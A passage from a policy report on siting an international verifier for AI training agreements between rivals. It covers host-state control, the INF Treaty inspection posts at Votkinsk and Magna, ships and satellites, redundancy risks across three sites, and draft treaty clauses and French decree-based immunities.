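| One site with each rival | Each can stop one site, and the other can retaliate | Each side's secrets can stay at home | Visitors have to check the host's machines |
| Several states | Depends on how many sites must work | More buildings to guard | Sites can check each other |
| A ship or satellite | Depends on the flag or registry state, ports and ground stations | Few people can get inside | Members cannot easily open a satellite after launch |

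A site on one rival's territory can be worse for one side than for the other. Suppose China wants to show that a military AI model meets a few general rules. A site in China would protect the model, and the United States would risk a false result but few secrets of its own. Harack and colleagues note that if the American tests were costly and secret, both sides would have strong reasons to fear a site on the other's territory.

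Siting the verifier at the seat of an existing international organisation would save time. The United States, Russia and China all have missions in Vienna, where the IAEA and the test-ban organisation have experienced inspectors. A department of the IAEA could use the agency's immunities from its first day, while a new organisation would need its own agreement. Vienna could probably accommodate the machines as well. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips with about 10 megawatts, so a verifier with 2,000 chips would need roughly 2 megawatts, a small fraction of ITER's supply.

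Vienna also has a reputation for espionage. For a long time, spying was a crime under Austrian law only when it harmed Austria, so a foreign agent who stole from an international organisation there was less likely to be prosecuted than in many other capitals. Members would want protection for the verifier written into Austrian law before sending it any secrets.

The United States and China share no land border, so a site that straddled a border would have to involve two other countries, perhaps one that the United States trusted more and one that China trusted more. If each country had its own complete set of machines, there would in effect be two separate sites close together. If a single machine lay across the border, either host could stop it, as at CERN.

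### The posts at Votkinsk and Magna

The United States and the Soviet Union tried paired sites under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. For 13 years from June 1988, each side had the right to monitor the gates of a missile plant in the other's country.

The Americans chose Votkinsk, west of the Ural Mountains. The plant there assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked from the outside like part of the banned SS-20. The United States had no comparable plant, so the Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. They had less to find there, but the arrangement meant that each government hosted the other's inspectors.

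Each post could have up to 30 inspectors. They watched the gates day and night, patrolled the perimeter and could examine vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. They had no general right to walk around inside the plant, so the host could keep its manufacturing secrets.

The inspectors had the inviolability of diplomats throughout their stay, which is much more protection than ITER's ordinary staff have. The host's police could not arrest them, enter their living quarters or offices, or seize their papers, and its courts could not try them for crimes. Only the inspectors' own government could waive this immunity. In return, each host received the inspectors' names in advance and could object to them, and inspectors needed its permission to travel in the surrounding area.

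A dispute in March 1990 showed why the inspectors' presence mattered. The Soviets moved missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans scan them with a newly installed X-ray machine, because the two sides disagreed about how to operate it. The Americans at the gate knew immediately which missiles had left unscanned. The governments then agreed on a procedure, and scanning began. By contrast, when Russian radiation stations stopped sending data in 2019, nobody from another country was there to see why.

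Both posts survived the collapse of the Soviet Union and closed in 2001, when the inspection period ended. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Inspectors at Votkinsk probably would not have found it even if they had stayed, because they could check only what left that plant.

Two rivals could each host a verifier. A site in China would re-run declared Chinese training, with American guards at the doors and American engineers testing the hardware, and a site in the United States would re-run declared American training with Chinese guards and engineers. Neither side would have to send its models abroad. If China shut out the Americans, the United States could shut out the Chinese the same day, and that threat should discourage both from acting first. But retaliation would leave neither side with a working verifier, so the threat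 deters only a government that still wants the agreement.

The two sites could also repeat each other's work and issue a finding only when their results agreed. Neither host could then clear itself by falsifying one result. The serious drawback is that each rival's secrets would have to enter the other's territory. A third site in another country, used only to settle disputed results, would expose fewer secrets.

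### Ships and satellites

A verifier on a ship would still have a host state. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship on the high seas is normally under the exclusive jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. That state's officers could board the ship and its courts could order it seized, so members would need much the same agreement with the flag state as with a state that provided land. The Convention leaves open the possibility of ships flying the flag of the United Nations or the IAEA, but neither organisation has a navy to protect them.

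A ship would also depend on ports for fuel, spare parts and changes of guard, and in port it would need immunity from the port state as well. Its main advantage is that it can leave, so a port state that threatened to cut off supplies might gain nothing if the ship could sail to another port. At sea, however, a hostile navy could board the ship far from any witnesses.

A similar rule applies in space, where the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. States that launch a satellite jointly have to decide which of them will register it. On the International Space Station, each partner kept jurisdiction over the modules it registered. Rivals could copy that arrangement, but they would first have to agree on how to connect the modules.

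If the verifier were on a satellite, host-state officials could not secretly gain physical access to it after launch. The members' engineers could not reach it either, so they could not replace a failed chip or look for a device that someone had hidden before launch. The satellite would also receive its commands through ground stations, each on some state's territory, and a government that controlled the only station could cut it off.

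### Three sites and a 10 percent risk

Suppose members put a complete verifier in each of three states, and each host independently has a 10 percent chance of blocking its site in a given year. The 10 percent is illustrative, since the record of disputes is too sparse to estimate the real figure.

If one site is enough, the members lose the service only when all three hosts block their sites. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If two sites must work, the members also lose the service when exactly two hosts block theirs. That adds 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 percent, for a total of 2.8 percent. If all three must work, the service continues only when no host blocks its site. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the members lose the service in 27.1 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for a single site.

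The risk of tampering, by contrast, favors requiring more sites to agree. Suppose each host has a 10 percent chance of corrupting its site. If members accept a finding from any one site, a single corrupt site can deceive them, and the chance that at least one is corrupt is 27.1 percent. If two sites must agree, members can be deceived only if at least two are corrupt and give the same false answer, and the chance of that is at most 2.8 percent. If all three must agree, the chance is at most 0.1 percent.

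Requiring two of the three sites to agree therefore keeps both risks at 2.8 percent or less, compared with 10 percent for a single site. Members might still want different rules for different findings. They could require all three sites to agree before accusing a state of cheating, but then one host friendly to a cheating state could protect it by reporting a different result.

The OPCW already uses several sites to guard against error and tampering. When a sample needs outside analysis, the OPCW sends parts of it to at least two approved laboratories in different countries, along with control samples whose contents it knows. A laboratory that invented a result would have to match the other laboratories' results without knowing which of its samples were controls.

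Extra sites increase the risk of spying. If all three sites receive readable copies of the same records and each host has an independent 10 percent chance of stealing them, the chance of at least one theft is 27.1 percent, whichever rule the members use for findings. The members can reduce this risk by dividing the encryption keys so that no site can read the records alone. But Harack and colleagues warn that when every key-holder has to take part, each one has a veto. If a system needed five keys held in five places, destroying any one key would stop it for good. If any three of the five were enough, the system would survive the loss of two.

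All these figures depend on the hosts acting independently, which allies may not do. The following table shows the chance of losing the service if two of the three hosts always block their sites together, and if all three do.

| Sites that must work | Hosts independent | Two hosts act together | All three act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 10% | 10% |
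| All three | 27.1% | 19% | 10% |

If two hosts are allied, the rule that any two sites must work is no better than having one site, because the allies can always stop the service by acting together. They could also falsify a finding, since two sites would be enough to issue a finding. Real allies do not coordinate every decision, so the risk would lie between the first two columns.

Switzerland, Singapore and Brazil would be less likely to act together as hosts than Switzerland, Austria and the Netherlands, which are in the same part of Europe, exchange electricity with their neighbours and apply most of the same sanctions. However, American exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore and Brazil, so the United States could hold up two of the three sites even if no host did anything. Members should therefore consider the suppliers each site depends on as well as its host.

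### Clauses for the agreement

Wherever the verifier is sited, its members will want more from the host than any one existing agreement provides. Most of the clauses they need already appear in one agreement or another, but a host would have a reasonable objection to each.

| Clause | Precedent | Host's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for staff and representatives whatever the relations between their states and the host | CERN and Switzerland | It would have to admit people it suspects of spying |
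| A yearly limit on inspections by the host | ITER and France | Dangers do not follow a timetable |
| A security reservation limited to listed subjects | ITER's list of the safety laws it must follow | Nobody can list every threat in advance |
| Binding arbitration with deadlines | The Claims Tribunal and the Netherlands | Foreigners would judge its national security |
| Long notice, or no exit without others' consent | The Bank for International Settlements | Later governments could not change course |
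| An agreed way to move or wipe the system | Estonia and Luxembourg, for handing over the machines | It could lose evidence of a crime, along with its investment |

A compromise on entry could follow the INF Treaty. Members could submit names well in advance, and the host could object to some but would have to give the rest visas for repeated visits. Objections should be limited, for example to one name in ten from each country, because otherwise the host could keep out everyone from a rival state.

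A yearly limit on inspections is easier to accept at a data centre than at a reactor. A data centre's main dangers to its neighbours are fire, batteries and generator fuel. If the designers put the batteries and fuel in separate rooms from the computers, the host's safety inspectors could visit them often without going near the secrets. At ITER, French officials decide whether they have found an anomaly that justifies extra visits. At a verifier, an engineer from a third country could make that decision.

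The security reservation will be the hardest clause to negotiate. A host might accept a narrower right than Switzerland kept at CERN if it could still act quickly. For example, the treaty could let the host order the machines shut down in an emergency but allow its officers into the computer rooms only with a guard from each rival. The host could then deal with most physical dangers, and the members would lose some working time but not their secrets. Each shutdown order could lapse after a few days unless an arbitrator extended it.

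The Claims Tribunal's agreement with the Netherlands sets a deadline for appointing arbitrators. A verifier also needs a deadline for the decision, because a ruling that took two years would come too late to catch a state that was cheating in the meantime. A government unwilling to let foreigners assess a threat to its security might still let them decide whether it gave notice, met the time limits and stayed out of the rooms it had promised not to enter.

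A five-year notice period for removing the verifier would outlast most of its chips. A host might object that housing the verifier could make it a target in a war between the members, and that it should be free to send the machines away when the danger grows. Members could respond by agreeing to a fixed term, such as ten years, and to faster removal if the host came under attack.

Harack and colleagues suggest that each rival might reserve the right to erase or destroy the verifier's computers on its own if it feared an attack on the building. This would protect secrets from a host that broke in, but a state expecting a bad result could also use it to destroy the evidence. Members could therefore keep the cryptographic commitments and a log of each check at another site. If a state wiped the machines during a check of its own work, the treaty could then treat that state as having failed to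 prove compliance, unless the log and the seals showed a break-in.

Moving the machines also requires permission to take them out of the country and, if the host is landlocked, transit agreements like those for Kazakhstan's fuel bank. To answer the host's complaint about its investment, members could leave behind the building, the generators and the power lines, which an ordinary data centre could still use.

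### Immunities by decree

Parliaments can take years to approve a host-state agreement, and both CERN and the Claims Tribunal started work before they had a full one. France has since created a faster route for organisations that want to set up there.

The French foreign ministry's *Ordonnance no 2022-533* (2022) lets the government grant temporary immunities to an international organisation by decree, after consulting the Conseil d'Etat, the government's legal adviser. The immunities last until a treaty between France and the organisation takes effect, for up to 24 months. The government can extend them by up to 12 months, but only if the two sides have concluded the treaty but it has not yet taken effect.

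The protection covers the organisation's premises, property, archives, documents and correspondence, and shields its assets from seizure. Officials are immune for their official acts, and the person in charge has the privileges of a diplomat. Experts on mission and people officially invited to take part in the work are personally inviolable unless the police catch them committing an offence. The chapter on international organisations contains no general security reservation like the one in CERN's agreement with Switzerland.

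The ordinance also limits immunity in private disputes, including those with employees and road accident victims. An organisation can rely on its immunity only if the other side has access to a fair and impartial way of settling the dispute. This condition would have helped Ary Spaans, the clerk whom the Claims Tribunal dismissed, and the subcontractors on CERN's tunnel.

A verifier would qualify only if states had created it by international agreement and given it its own legal personality. Rivals that started with an association instead would get fewer privileges and immunities. An association with at least three member states, including France, can obtain immunity from civil suits and some tax exemptions, but the ordinance does not make its premises inviolable.

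The deadline could also give the host leverage. After two or three years the members would have installed their machines, and the temporary immunities would end if the permanent agreement was not in force. A host government that wanted better terms could let the negotiations run on. Members could use the temporary period to build the verifier and test it with harmless data, and send their secrets only after the permanent agreement had taken effect.
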